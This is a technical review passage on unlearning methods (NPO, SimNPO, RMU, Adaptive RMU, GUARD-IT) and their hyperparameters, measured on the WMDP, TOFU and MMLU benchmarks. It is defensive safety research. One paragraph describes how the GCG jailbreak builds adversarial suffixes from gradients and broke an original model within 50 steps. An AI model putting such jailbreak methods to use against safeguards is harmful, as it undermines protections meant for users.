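Fan and colleagues argue that comparing each text with the original model misdirects the push, because the weight depends only on how far the text's probability has fallen from its starting value. A text that the original model had memorised starts with a high probability, so it can lose much of that probability, and most of the push, while remaining easy for the model to produce.

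To test this, they split TOFU's 5% forget set in two and trained Llama-2-7B on one half and the material to be kept, so that the model memorised only that half of the forget set. They then unlearned both halves. They scored forgetting with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, where 1 means that the test finds no difference. NPO scored 0.47 on the unmemorised half and 0.00 on the memorised half. Their alternative, SimNPO, scored 0.70 on both and kept more utility (0.57 against 0.49).

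SimNPO drops the original model from the loss and divides the log-probability by the length of the text:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β)·log σ(−(β/n)·log π − γ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and γ is a margin, which Fan and colleagues normally set to zero. The quantity (1/n)·log π is the average log-probability per token. For a question with an answer, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) specifies that the average covers only the answer's tokens. If g = π^(1/n) is the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token, then with γ = 0 the gradient is

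∇L_SimNPO = (1/n)·[2g^β / (1 + g^β)]·∇log π

This looks like NPO's gradient with g in place of r and an extra factor of 1/n. The factor stops long texts from dominating, and the exponent no longer contains the length. As β approaches zero, the bracket approaches 1 and SimNPO becomes GA with each text's gradient divided by the text's length.

Because g is a probability per token and falls much more slowly than r, SimNPO needs a larger β than NPO. On the same 5% task, Fan and colleagues searched β between 0.05 and 0.2 for NPO and between 1.5 and 3.5 for SimNPO. The ranges are closer once NPO's β is multiplied by the answer length n, since βn runs from 1 to 4 for a 20-token answer. At β = 2.5, SimNPO's bracket falls to one half when the typical token's probability is 0.64.

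The margin γ multiplies g^β by e^γ, so raising γ strengthens the push and delays the fade. With β = 2.5 and γ = 2, the bracket starts at 1.76 for a perfectly memorised text and falls to 0.5 only when the typical token's probability drops to 0.29.

Removing the original model also makes SimNPO's weight depend on how well the model predicts a text in absolute terms, which is a bigger problem on WMDP than on TOFU. After fine-tuning on TOFU, a typical token in the forget set has a probability of about 0.99, so the bracket starts near 1. Zephyr-7B is not fine-tuned on the WMDP papers before unlearning. If a passage starts with an average log-probability of −2 per token, g is 0.135, and the bracket starts at only 0.013 with β = 2.5, compared with 0.54 with β = 0.5. Although β no longer has to be adjusted for the length of the texts, it still has to be adjusted for how predictable they are, so a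 value from TOFU may again be much too large.

### What has been measured

The two papers that introduced these methods do not sweep β on WMDP. Zhang and colleagues vary β on synthetic data, where NPO's path approaches GA's as β shrinks, and their language-model experiments use only TOFU. Fan and colleagues vary β and γ together for SimNPO, also on TOFU. The forgetting score tended towards zero when β was too small or γ too large. Both changes strengthen the push, and because the score measures similarity to a retrained model, removing too much lowers it just as removing too little does. At any fixed β, raising γ reduced utility, and γ = 0 gave the best balance between forgetting and utility at every β they tried.

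For WMDP, Fan and colleagues unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B for 125 steps with a retain weight of 5. They tried values of β from 0.05 to 7.5 for both methods but report only the final scores after this search, not the scores for each β.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65% | 59% |
| NPO | 26% | 44% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 48% |

Both methods brought the model down to chance level on biology, but it also lost a lot of general knowledge, with MMLU falling 15 points under NPO and 11 under SimNPO. These losses are much smaller than with GA, which took MMLU down to chance level when Yang and colleagues ran it on the same model for the same number of steps at a similar learning rate. However, the two set-ups differ in more than the forget loss, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the fading push. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that both methods still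 work by driving the model away from its original state, and that the resulting loss of utility is especially evident on WMDP.

Without scores at each β, we cannot tell how much of that loss better tuning could have avoided, or whether SimNPO's four-point lead would hold across the whole trade-off frontier. The damage may also be larger than these scores indicate, since *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) finds that MMLU misses some of the over-forgetting caused by methods such as NPO.

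## Representation-based unlearning: layer, steering coefficient and target

Representation-based methods change a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it passes from layer to layer, whereas gradient ascent (GA) and NPO change its output probabilities. The best-known representation-based method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to produce the same meaningless vector at one layer whenever the text is hazardous, which leaves the later layers with little usable information. Unlike GA, RMU has a natural stopping point, because its forget loss reaches zero when the activation matches the target. Where that point lies depends on the layer and on the length of the target vector, and a length that works at one layer can have almost no effect at another.

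### One step of RMU

For every token, the model carries a vector through its layers (32 of them in Zephyr-7B). Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. Before training, RMU needs a chosen layer ℓ, a frozen copy of the original model and a random direction u. The training program makes u by drawing each component at random between 0 and 1 and scaling the whole vector to length 1, then keeps u fixed for the entire run.

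1. The program runs a batch of forget texts through the model as far as layer ℓ and computes the squared distance between their activation h and the target: L_forget = ‖h − c·u‖². The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and c is the steering coefficient, which sets the length of the target.
2. It runs a batch of retain texts through both the model and the frozen copy and compares their activations at the same layer: L_retain = ‖h_retain − h_frozen‖².
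3. It adds the two losses, multiplying the retain loss by α, and updates weights only in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ.

The gradient of the forget loss with respect to the activation h is 2(h − c·u), so it shrinks as h approaches the target c·u. The retain gradient is zero at the first step because the model and its frozen copy are still identical, so the retain term takes effect only after the model has started to change, as in GradDiff.

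The components of the random direction u are all positive, so any two draws point in broadly similar directions. In a model with thousands of components, the cosine similarity of two draws (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) is very close to (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. Repeating a run with a new u therefore tests only a narrow range of possible targets.

Most of the evidence on RMU's own settings comes from Dang, Pham and colleagues' *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024). For Zephyr-7B, they used a steering coefficient of c = 6.5, taken from earlier work, with layer 7, a retain weight of 1,200, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 500 steps at a batch size of 4. They truncated biology passages to 512 tokens and cybersecurity passages to 768. With these settings, RMU lowered WMDP-Bio from 63.7% to 28.8% and WMDP-Cyber from 43.5% to 28.8%,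 while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

### From CUT to RMU

In the first version of their WMDP paper, Li and colleagues proposed a precursor with a more deliberate target. Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT) starts from keywords such as "penetration testing". For each one, the program gives the frozen model a prompt that calls it a novice in the subject and another that calls it an expert, then subtracts the expert activation from the novice one. The difference, called a control vector, is supposed to represent the absence of knowledge. At each step the program picks a control vector at random and uses this forget loss:

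L_forget = ‖h − (h_frozen + c·h_control)‖²

RMU keeps CUT's retain loss and three updated layers but changes the target. It replaces the control vector with a random direction and drops the frozen activation. CUT shifts the activation of each forget text, so its targets still differ between texts, whereas RMU uses the same target for all of them.

The results give little support to Li and colleagues' earlier argument that control vectors are more precise than a generic direction. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, with a 1.5-point drop in MMLU. RMU, which uses a random direction, reached similar scores in the run by Dang and colleagues, with a 1.3-point drop in MMLU. The comparison is rough because the CUT scores come from the larger first release of the benchmark.

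The change also made the coefficient harder to set. A control vector is the difference between two activations at the same layer, so it will tend to be longer at layers where activations are longer, and the length of CUT's target partly scales with the activations at that layer. RMU's u always has length 1, so the right scale has to come from c alone.

### Comparing c with the length of the activation

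Whether 6.5 is large or small depends on how long activations normally are at the chosen layer. They usually get longer with depth, since each layer adds to the vector it receives. In an invented example, the normal length n is 2 at an early layer and 20 at a deep one, the activation starts at right angles to u, and the updated layers learn to add c·u to it without removing anything.

| | Early layer (n = 2) | Deep layer (n = 20) |
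|---|---|---|
| Target length at c = 6.5, relative to n | 3.25 | 0.325 |
| Angle by which the activation turns | 73° | 18° |
| Share of the forget loss removed | 91% | 10% |
| Coefficient for the same effect as c = 6.5 at the early layer | 6.5 | 65 |

The angle is arctan(c/n) and the share of the loss removed is c²/(n² + c²), so both depend only on the ratio of c to n. At the early layer, the added vector is much larger than the original activation, so the later layers receive something close to the target. At the deep layer, the activation still points mostly in its original direction. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from the original activation, which the model would have to cancel to reduce the loss further.

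Unlearning is therefore weak when c is too small, even if training appears to run normally. An example may be the RMU baseline in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, which used c = 2 and layer 7 on three Llama models with 16, 28 and 32 layers. In the task of forgetting 1% of the TOFU authors, it scored 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02 for forgetting, whereas models retrained without those authors scored about 0.6. The number of passes through the data was tuned, but c and the layer were not. The learning rate was also a fifth of the one Dang and colleagues used, so the low coefficient may not be the only cause.

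A very large c can make a previously well-balanced retain weight α too small, and the updates can then push activations on ordinary texts towards u as well. At the start of training, the forget gradient has a length of about 2√(n² + c²), so raising c from 6.5 to 65 at the early layer makes it almost ten times longer, while the formula for the retain gradient stays the same. Anyone who changes c should therefore expect to search for α again.

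### What steering does to the model's answers

Dang and colleagues explain RMU's effect on answers in terms of token confidence. They assume that unlearning has succeeded, so that the activation of every token in a forget text is c·u + ε at layer ℓ, where ε is a small random error. Write g for all the layers above ℓ and W for the final matrix that turns activations into logits. To a first approximation, the logits for the next token are

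W·g(c·u + ε) ≈ W·[g(c·u) + J·ε]

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g at c·u. The first term is the same for every hazardous question because neither c nor u depends on the prompt. Anything that distinguishes one question from another has to come through ε. If ε follows a normal distribution, so do the logits, with a spread that depends on how strongly the later layers react to small changes near c·u. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model will have low confidence and give wrong or nonsensical answers.

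The argument explains how the model's output stops depending on the question, but it doesn't show that the model has low confidence. g(c·u) could strongly favour one token, such as the letter A on every question, which would also produce a score near 25%. Dang and colleagues suggest that a larger c could make the logits more random because the variance of c·u grows with c². But this is the variance over possible draws of u, and each run uses only one draw.

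To test the idea, they had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP and recorded the highest logit at every token. After RMU, these values were lower and more tightly clustered than in the original model. This fits the prediction, but a token's probability depends on the gaps between logits, so a lower maximum doesn't by itself prove lower confidence.

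The same assumption could explain why RMU resists one kind of jailbreak. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) builds a nonsense suffix for a prompt by using gradients to find tokens that make a harmful answer more likely. If the activation at layer ℓ is nearly constant, changing the prompt hardly affects the output, and the gradients carry almost no information. Li and colleagues had seen similar resistance with CUT. In a test with only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, GCG jailbroke the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. CUT's target varies with the prompt, so a constant activation cannot be the whole explanation.

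### The measured effect of c

Dang and colleagues compared steering coefficients c of 1, 2, 5 and 10 at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B. As c rose, the activations on forget texts aligned more closely with the target direction u, and at 5 and 10 most of the cosine similarities were close to 1. A larger c also made WMDP accuracy fall faster and further, but it significantly lowered MMLU accuracy. The coefficient therefore controls a trade-off between forgetting and utility, much as the learning rate does in GA.

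They also derive a formula for the best c. It treats the later layers as a linear map J and, leaving out the small error ε, gives

c = (‖J·h‖ / ‖J·u‖)·cos(J·u, J·h)

where h is the average activation on forget texts. They read this as showing that a larger c goes with closer alignment. However, the formula comes from minimising the change in the later layers' output, so it gives the point along u that disturbs the model least. Unlearning needs to disturb the model on these texts. The measured cosine similarities are better evidence for the link between c and alignment, and the simple geometry of the two-layer example predicts it as well.

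To see how c should change with depth, Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to the average activation and measured the relative change in the output of later layers. In Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, deeper layers were less sensitive. They conclude that c should be smaller in early layers and larger in later ones, although their preprint mistakenly calls for a larger c in both cases. The measure divides the change by the size of the output, so larger activations in deeper layers would be enough to produce this pattern.

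### Why a fixed coefficient fails in deeper layers

Dang and colleagues then kept c at 6.5 and varied the unlearning layer in Zephyr-7B from layer 3 to layer 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and was ineffective from layer 11 onwards. At the early layers, activations on forget texts started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. At the deeper layers, they started out longer than 6.5 and their length hardly changed, so the forget loss never converged.

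The lengths didn't change even though the distance to the target is greater at deep layers and the gradient is correspondingly larger. A likely reason is that RMU may update only three layers. Those layers can reach a long target by adding roughly the same vector to the activations of every hazardous text, but to reach a short target from a long activation, they have to cancel everything the earlier, frozen layers contributed, which differs for each text. Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that longer targets work at many of the same layers.

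### Adaptive RMU

Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length separately for each forget text. It replaces c with a multiple of the length that the text's activation had in the original model:

L_forget = ‖h − b·‖h_frozen‖·u‖²

The multiplier is β in the paper, but b here to avoid confusion with the NPO coefficient. With b = 5, the target is 10 units long at the early layer of the two-layer example and 100 at the deep one. In both cases, adding the target vector turns the activation by 79° and removes 96% of the forget loss. The training program can store the original lengths, so the method adds almost no computation. The search covered b values of 2, 3, 5 and 10, and the reported results use 5.

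| Zephyr-7B, layer 7 | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU, c = 6.5 | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU, b = 5 | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

At layer 7, Adaptive RMU lowered the biology score by another 5 points and the cybersecurity score by another 2, but it also lowered MMLU by nearly 2 more points. A longer target alone could explain this. If activations at layer 7 are normally longer than 1.3, then b = 5 gives a target longer than 6.5, and ordinary RMU with a larger c might reach a similar result. Dang and colleagues did not tune c for this comparison, so it doesn't show which method has the better trade-off frontier at that layer.

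Adaptive RMU's advantage is clearer in deeper layers. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, its scores were 15.6% lower than RMU's on biology and 9.6% lower on cybersecurity (apparently in percentage points). Over layers 3 to 10, they were 13.1% and 3.6% lower. These averages show that a target scaled to the activation works at more layers than a fixed target of 6.5, but not that it works better than a fixed target chosen separately for each layer.

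Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they still had to find b by grid search. They argue that the search takes less compute because one value of b can serve every layer, whereas RMU needs a new c for each. One value does work across layers for setting the length of the target, but the quality of the result still varies a great deal from layer to layer.

### Choosing the layer

Li and colleagues train only three layers because they found this sufficient and it saves memory. They don't derive the position of those layers from theory, so the choice of an early layer such as 7 is open to the criticism that it came from trial and error and might not carry over to another model. Dang and colleagues offer a partial answer: RMU with c = 6.5 works only where activations have small norms, which is in the early layers. This can't be the full explanation, because scaling the target did not make every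 layer equally good.

It did not. Adaptive RMU was run with b = 5 at every layer from 3 to 31 in three more models. Each cell below gives per cent accuracy on WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Cyber and MMLU.

| Unlearning layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.8 / 41.1 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 43.9 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 44.1 / 58.7 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 37.7 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 24.5 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 24.8 / 54.9 |
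| 7 | 26.1 / 25.5 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 26.8 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 39.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 27.3 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 26.6 / 47.3 |
| 9 | 26.2 / 25.6 / 56.8 | 36.0 / 26.3 / 59.6 | 25.7 / 26.4 / 53.0 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 26.1 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 32.3 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 25.7 / 35.1 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 28.0 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 27.5 / 56.7 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 40.6 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 43.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 43.4 / 58.2 |

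Layer 7 gave a good result in all three models, with losses of 2 to 3.5 points on MMLU, but a neighbouring layer could be much worse. In Yi-6B, layers 7 and 9 brought biology accuracy down to about 26%, while layer 8 left it at 63.3%. In Mistral-7B, MMLU was 8 points lower with layer 8 than with layer 7, and 20 points lower with layer 11. The scores don't show how much of this variation comes from the layer rather than from chance differences between runs. Either way, anyone who tries only one layer could easily misjudge the method.

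Early layers are not always best. On Mistral-7B, layer 17 brought both WMDP scores to within 3 points of chance and kept one more point of MMLU than layer 7. The original preference for early layers came partly from the fixed steering coefficient.

The best layer may also depend on the subject. Unlearning at layer 3 of Mistral-7B cut biology accuracy to 28.0%, but cybersecurity stayed at 42.1%. At layer 23, biology was at 52.4% and cybersecurity at 27.7%. Using a single layer for both subjects is a compromise, and averaging the two WMDP scores would hide the difference between them.

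The settings also don't carry over reliably to other forget sets. Dang and colleagues used layer 7 and b = 5 on Zephyr-7B to remove knowledge of economics, law and physics. Accuracy on those subjects fell close to chance, but accuracy on the rest of MMLU also dropped, from 58.9% to 39.4%. The same settings had lowered MMLU accuracy by only 3 points when used to remove the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP.

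### Steering while the model runs

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* describes GUARD-IT, a method that involves no training, so searching over layers and coefficients takes much less compute. GUARD-IT groups the forget texts by topic and stores each group's average activation at a chosen layer. A small separate encoder then checks whether each incoming query resembles any group. If it does, GUARD-IT takes the stored forget activation, removes the component it shares with retain texts, and subtracts the result from the model's activation. Other queries pass through unchanged.

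GUARD-IT scales the vector to the typical length of activations at that layer, then subtracts a fraction s of it (α in the paper) from the activation. It then restores the activation to its original length, so only the direction changes. The target therefore can't be too short for a deep layer, as it can in RMU, but s must still be chosen.

For TOFU, the paper reports a sweep over layers and ten values of s, from 0.1 to 1.0, on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Its main score is the harmonic mean of utility and forgetting. At s = 0.1, layers 1 to 4 scored between 0.52 and 0.67, while layers 9 to 14 scored between 0.13 and 0.39. However, a gibberish classifier rated the answers from layers 1 and 2 poorly at s = 0.2 or below. Among settings that kept answers fluent, layers 4 and 7 at s = 0.2 scored best. Utility was 0.60 at every layer and every s because the encoder kept the intervention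 from being applied to unrelated queries. A poor choice of layer in GUARD-IT therefore damages only answers about the forgotten material, whereas in RMU it can also damage the rest of the model.

This sweep led to the rule of steering about a quarter of the way through the model. The paper used layers 4, 7 and 8 for Llama models with 16, 28 and 32 layers, then applied the same fraction to Gemma and Qwen models without a new sweep. It suggests that early layers suit unlearning because they encode facts about particular people and things, and because an early change leaves more layers in which the model can recover coherent output. The rule is approximate, since a wider search on the 32-layer Llama found that layers 9 and 11 scored better than layer 8.

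The values of s transferred less well. They were 0.2 or 0.3 for the Llama models, 0.5 for the Gemma models and 1.0 for the Qwen models. This fivefold range is surprising because scaling by activation length was meant to make the same s turn activations by a similar angle in every model. The paper attributes the range to differences in activation scaling between model families, but the procedure should already have corrected for that. Adaptive RMU might need a different b for each family for the same unknown reason.

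The quarter-depth rule would also be risky for RMU. For a 32-layer model it gives layer 8, where Adaptive RMU failed on Yi-6B and considerably damaged Mistral-7B. GUARD-IT changes activations directly, whereas RMU trains three layers to produce the change, so there is no strong reason to expect the same layer to be best for both.

GUARD-IT's final scores on Zephyr-7B, 26.5% on WMDP-Cyber and 58.1% on MMLU, are slightly better than the published RMU scores of 28.2% and 57.5%. The WMDP gap of less than 2 points is small relative to the sampling error, and the encoder probably accounts for much of the retained MMLU accuracy. GUARD-IT also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it protects only models that a company serves without releasing the weights.

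The paper claims that layer choice matters more on WMDP than on TOFU, but it gives no WMDP scores for individual layers to support this. The tables from Dang and colleagues show that layer choice can matter a great deal on WMDP, but they cover a different method and include no TOFU runs. The paper explains the difference by saying that WMDP tests higher-level reasoning, while TOFU tests recall of memorised facts. This is doubtful for part of WMDP, since many of its questions ask for a specific technical fact.

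## Learning rate, number of steps and when to stop

Every method that trains the model needs a learning rate and a number of steps, while only some have a steering coefficient or a β. With AdamW, the product of the learning rate and the number of steps roughly limits how far each weight can move. How far the weights need to move varies widely between methods, and the training loss is a poor guide to when to stop.

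### How far AdamW moves a weight

For each weight θ, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square. With the usual settings, one step is

m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

θ ← θ − η·m̂/√v̂

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), but this hardly matters in such short runs. *Beyond Forgetting* uses a decay of 0.02 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so decay shrinks a weight by only 0.05% over 500 steps.

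If the gradient is the same at every step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so the weight moves by exactly η, however large or small g is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, its values partly cancel in m̂ and the weight moves less. A typical RMU run on WMDP goes once through 600 forget texts in batches of 4, which makes 150 steps. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a weight can therefore move by about

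150 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0075

at most, and only if its gradient points the same way throughout.

This limit is rough because the two averages react at different speeds. The average m̂ follows a change in the gradient within about ten steps, while v̂ can reflect the last thousand. When the gradient grows during a run, as in GA, the steps can exceed η for a while. When it shrinks, as in NPO, v̂ still contains the earlier, larger values, so the steps shrink too. For example, after 75 steps with a constant gradient and 75 with a gradient a tenth as large, a step is only about 0.14η, so in a run this short AdamW preserves much of the decline in NPO's updates.

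Scaling the whole loss does not change AdamW's step, because it scales m̂ and √v̂ equally, but changing the relative weight of the forget and retain losses can. Suppose that, for one parameter, the forget loss has a steady gradient of 3 and the retain loss has a steady gradient of −1. With a weight of α on the retain loss, the total is 3 − α. Raising α from 1 to 2 would halve the step under plain gradient descent. Under AdamW, the parameter moves down by η at both values, but at α = 4 it moves up by η. When the two gradients conflict like this, α largely determines which way the parameter moves, while the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far.

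### Settings in WMDP experiments

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a learning rate seven times higher for RMU than for NPO on Zephyr-7B. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) also searched higher rates for RMU than for NPO on that model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan and colleagues) instead searched the same range of rates for all twelve methods on Llama-3-8B. The last column of the table multiplies the learning rate by the number of steps, which gives the distance limit if the runs used AdamW at a constant rate.

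| Source | Method | Learning rate | Steps | Limit per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | RMU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 150 | 0.0075 |
| Pal and colleagues | NPO | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 140 | 0.001 |
| *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* | RMU | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 200 | 0.002 to 0.2 |
| *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* | NPO | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| *Beyond Forgetting* | Representation-based | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 0.025 |
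| Fan and colleagues | Twelve methods | 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 125 | 0.001 to 0.006 |

RMU probably tolerates higher rates because it changes only three layers and its forget loss has a target. Fan and colleagues searched a range that starts above the 7 × 10⁻⁶ that Pal and colleagues used for NPO, so the range may not suit every method equally well. However, the two groups used different models. A rate that suits one benchmark can also be far too high or too low for another. For RMU, Pal and colleagues used 10⁻³ on the books in MUSE, 20 times their rate on WMDP.

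Published WMDP experiments tend to report a search range and a final score, but not the accuracy at each learning rate tried, so they don't show how quickly the result worsens on either side of the best value. One set of baselines does show how bad an unsuitable configuration can be. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) ran GA, GradDiff and NPO with the default settings of OpenUnlearning, a software toolkit, and RMU under its original protocol. After biology unlearning, all four models scored between 23% and 27% on MMLU, down from 57.7%.

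RMU's MMLU score ended at 23.0% in these runs, whereas Dang and colleagues kept 56.8% with the same method on Zephyr-7B. The score was identical to four digits after biology and cybersecurity unlearning, and GA had the same score after cybersecurity unlearning. Models that give the same letter for every question would produce this pattern. The baselines' low WMDP scores are therefore evidence of collapse. The comparison with the paper's own method, which kept 56.5% on MMLU, mostly reflects the baselines' settings.

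The learning rate and the number of steps have to be tuned together. A rate that works well in a 30-step trial can move the weights up to five times as far in a 150-step run. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tuned methods on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about well-known people. It judged one-epoch trials (one pass through the data) an unreliable guide to the right rate, so it chose the rate at the full number of epochs.

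### A ranking that reverses with the learning rate

If two methods need to move the weights different distances, a shared learning rate can put one of them outside its working range. This happened in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, which made LLaVA-1.5-7B forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, then tested it with new images and rephrased questions. RMU beat KL Min (GA with a KL penalty) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but lost to it at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

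The paper then searched four learning rates for each method and chose 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both RMU and KL Min on LLaVA. In the final ranking of nine methods, KL Min came third and RMU fifth. The comparison at 10⁻⁵ was therefore misleading, mainly because KL Min had hardly started to unlearn at that rate.

On a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, RMU came fourth and KL Min seventh. But the search for KL Min went no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁵, and at that rate the model's accuracy on the forgotten concepts fell by only 2% to 3%, so a higher rate might have worked better. Across the two models, 12 of the 16 chosen learning rates were at the edge of the range searched, so the best values may well lie outside it. Searching separately for each method is fairer than using a shared setting only if the ranges are wide enough.

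Unlearning can also go abruptly from having no effect to having a strong one as the learning rate increases. IDK, which trains the model to answer "I don't know", left accuracy on fruits almost unchanged after eight epochs at learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, but it succeeded at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Someone who stopped the search at 10⁻⁴ would have concluded that IDK doesn't work on this task.

The general lesson should carry over to text models, because their unlearning losses also differ in scale and shape. On LLaVA, the chosen rates differed 200-fold, from 10⁻⁶ for GA to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for IDK. These particular rates and the winning method may not carry over, because the runs used a single seed and trained LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the model that usually need higher learning rates than the model's own weights. The score also combined questions with and without images. RMU cut accuracy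 on LLaVA's image questions by 95% but on text-only questions by 13%, whereas it is among the stronger methods on WMDP, which is entirely text.

### Why the training loss doesn't show when to stop

*UnlearningSoup* compared the training loss with the actual result on TOFU, where Llama-3.2-1B had to forget 10% of the invented authors. It varied the random seed and the learning rate and measured each result with a deviation score:

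D = 100·√(F² + (1 − R)²)

F is the model's score on the forget set and R is its score on the retain set, both between 0 and 1. Lower D is better. The original model, if it answers everything (F = R = 1), has a D of 100, and so does a collapsed model that answers nothing (F = R = 0). A model with F = 0.1 and R = 0.8 has a D of 22. As unlearning continued, the training loss kept moving in one direction, while D first fell and then rose again.

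The GA and NPO losses can keep falling after the useful forgetting is complete, so a rule that stops training when the loss levels off or reaches a fixed value may not stop at the best model. The training program therefore has to measure forgetting and utility during the run. On the 1B model, one GradDiff run took about 10 minutes, while a check with one metric, extraction strength, took 3 seconds and a full evaluation took under 3 minutes, so frequent checks are practical. Extraction strength measures how readily a model can complete a text from its opening. Verbatim recall is not the target for WMDP, so a sample of WMDP and MMLU questions would be a better check there.

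The same rise and fall is likely on hazardous knowledge, but probably at a different number of steps. TOFU uses a small model and facts learned in a recent round of fine-tuning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, NPO removed most fine-tuned knowledge within the first epoch, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly under identical settings. A stopping point chosen on TOFU could therefore be too early for WMDP. The problem also appears on MUSE, where *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that GA and a version of NPO designed to resist relearning both lost utility as the number of steps increased.

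Existing stopping rules mostly measure only one side of the trade-off between forgetting and general capability. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) stops when a measure such as verbatim recall of the forget set falls below a threshold, and otherwise adds another layer to those being trained and continues. On its own, this criterion would also accept a collapsed model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) instead stops when the prediction loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has risen by a set amount.

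In that work, the researchers chose a WikiText threshold for each method so that accuracy approached 25% on WMDP subsets while MMLU accuracy remained reasonable. The threshold mainly controls the number of steps, so using it replaces one setting that needs tuning with another. The subsets contain only 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions, so scores near 25% have a standard error of 3 to 4 points, which is too large to locate the stopping point precisely.

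A drop in utility is not always a reason to stop, because it may be temporary. The method in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* trains a model on its own sampled answers until its answers to forget questions collapse to a single response. Utility fell in the epoch when this happened and then quickly recovered. Nothing suggests that gradient ascent would recover similarly, so how long to wait before stopping depends on the method.

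Stopping earlier also can't repair an update that damages the model from the start. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) adds a short extra phase of training to models that other methods have unlearned. On TOFU with a 1B model, it tested phases of 20 and 40 steps, as well as three rules that ended the phase once the forget answers became improbable enough. The GradDiff model had a utility of zero in all five cases. The paper concludes that the extra phase failed because it targeted the wrong things, not because it lasted too long.

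### How many forget texts and how many passes

Epochs are a poor measure of run length because the number of steps in each one depends on the size of the forget set. Pal and colleagues showed how much this matters when they unlearned Zephyr-7B with random subsets of the WMDP texts. For each subject, their full forget set was the first 600 texts. With subsets of 60 or 30, they made more passes over the texts so that RMU still took 150 steps and NPO 140. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on WMDP, then on MMLU. Subset results are averages over five random draws.

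| Forget texts | Passes | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | RMU, cyber | NPO, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7 / 58.5 | 64.7 / 58.5 | 44.5 / 58.5 | 44.5 / 58.5 |
| 600 | About 1 | 30.5 / 57.5 | 25.9 / 52.2 | 26.4 / 57.9 | 31.8 / 56.8 |
| 60 | About 10 | 27.6 / 56.7 | 25.5 / 50.7 | 26.0 / 58.0 | 31.8 / 56.9 |
| 30 | About 20 | 28.0 / 56.7 | 27.5 / 54.1 | 26.7 / 57.9 | 32.8 / 57.2 |

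Unlearning with 30 texts worked about as well as with 600. Pal and colleagues call this a coreset effect, where a coreset is a small subset that can stand in for the whole. Choosing the texts by any of three more elaborate methods gave little or no improvement over choosing them at random. With RMU, even six texts matched the full set on biology, but only after more than 70 passes. At a batch size of 4, that is roughly 100 steps, close to the normal run's 150. Within this range, the number of steps mattered much more than the number of different texts.

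To explain the effect, Pal and colleagues used a language model to extract biosecurity keywords from the subsets, then unlearned on the keywords alone for 300 epochs. This produced most, but not all, of the forgetting. The methods seem to respond more to a field's vocabulary, which a few texts can supply, than to individual facts. Pal and colleagues suggest that the forget texts overlap heavily and that the benchmark may be easier than it looks. A more varied forget set might need more examples.

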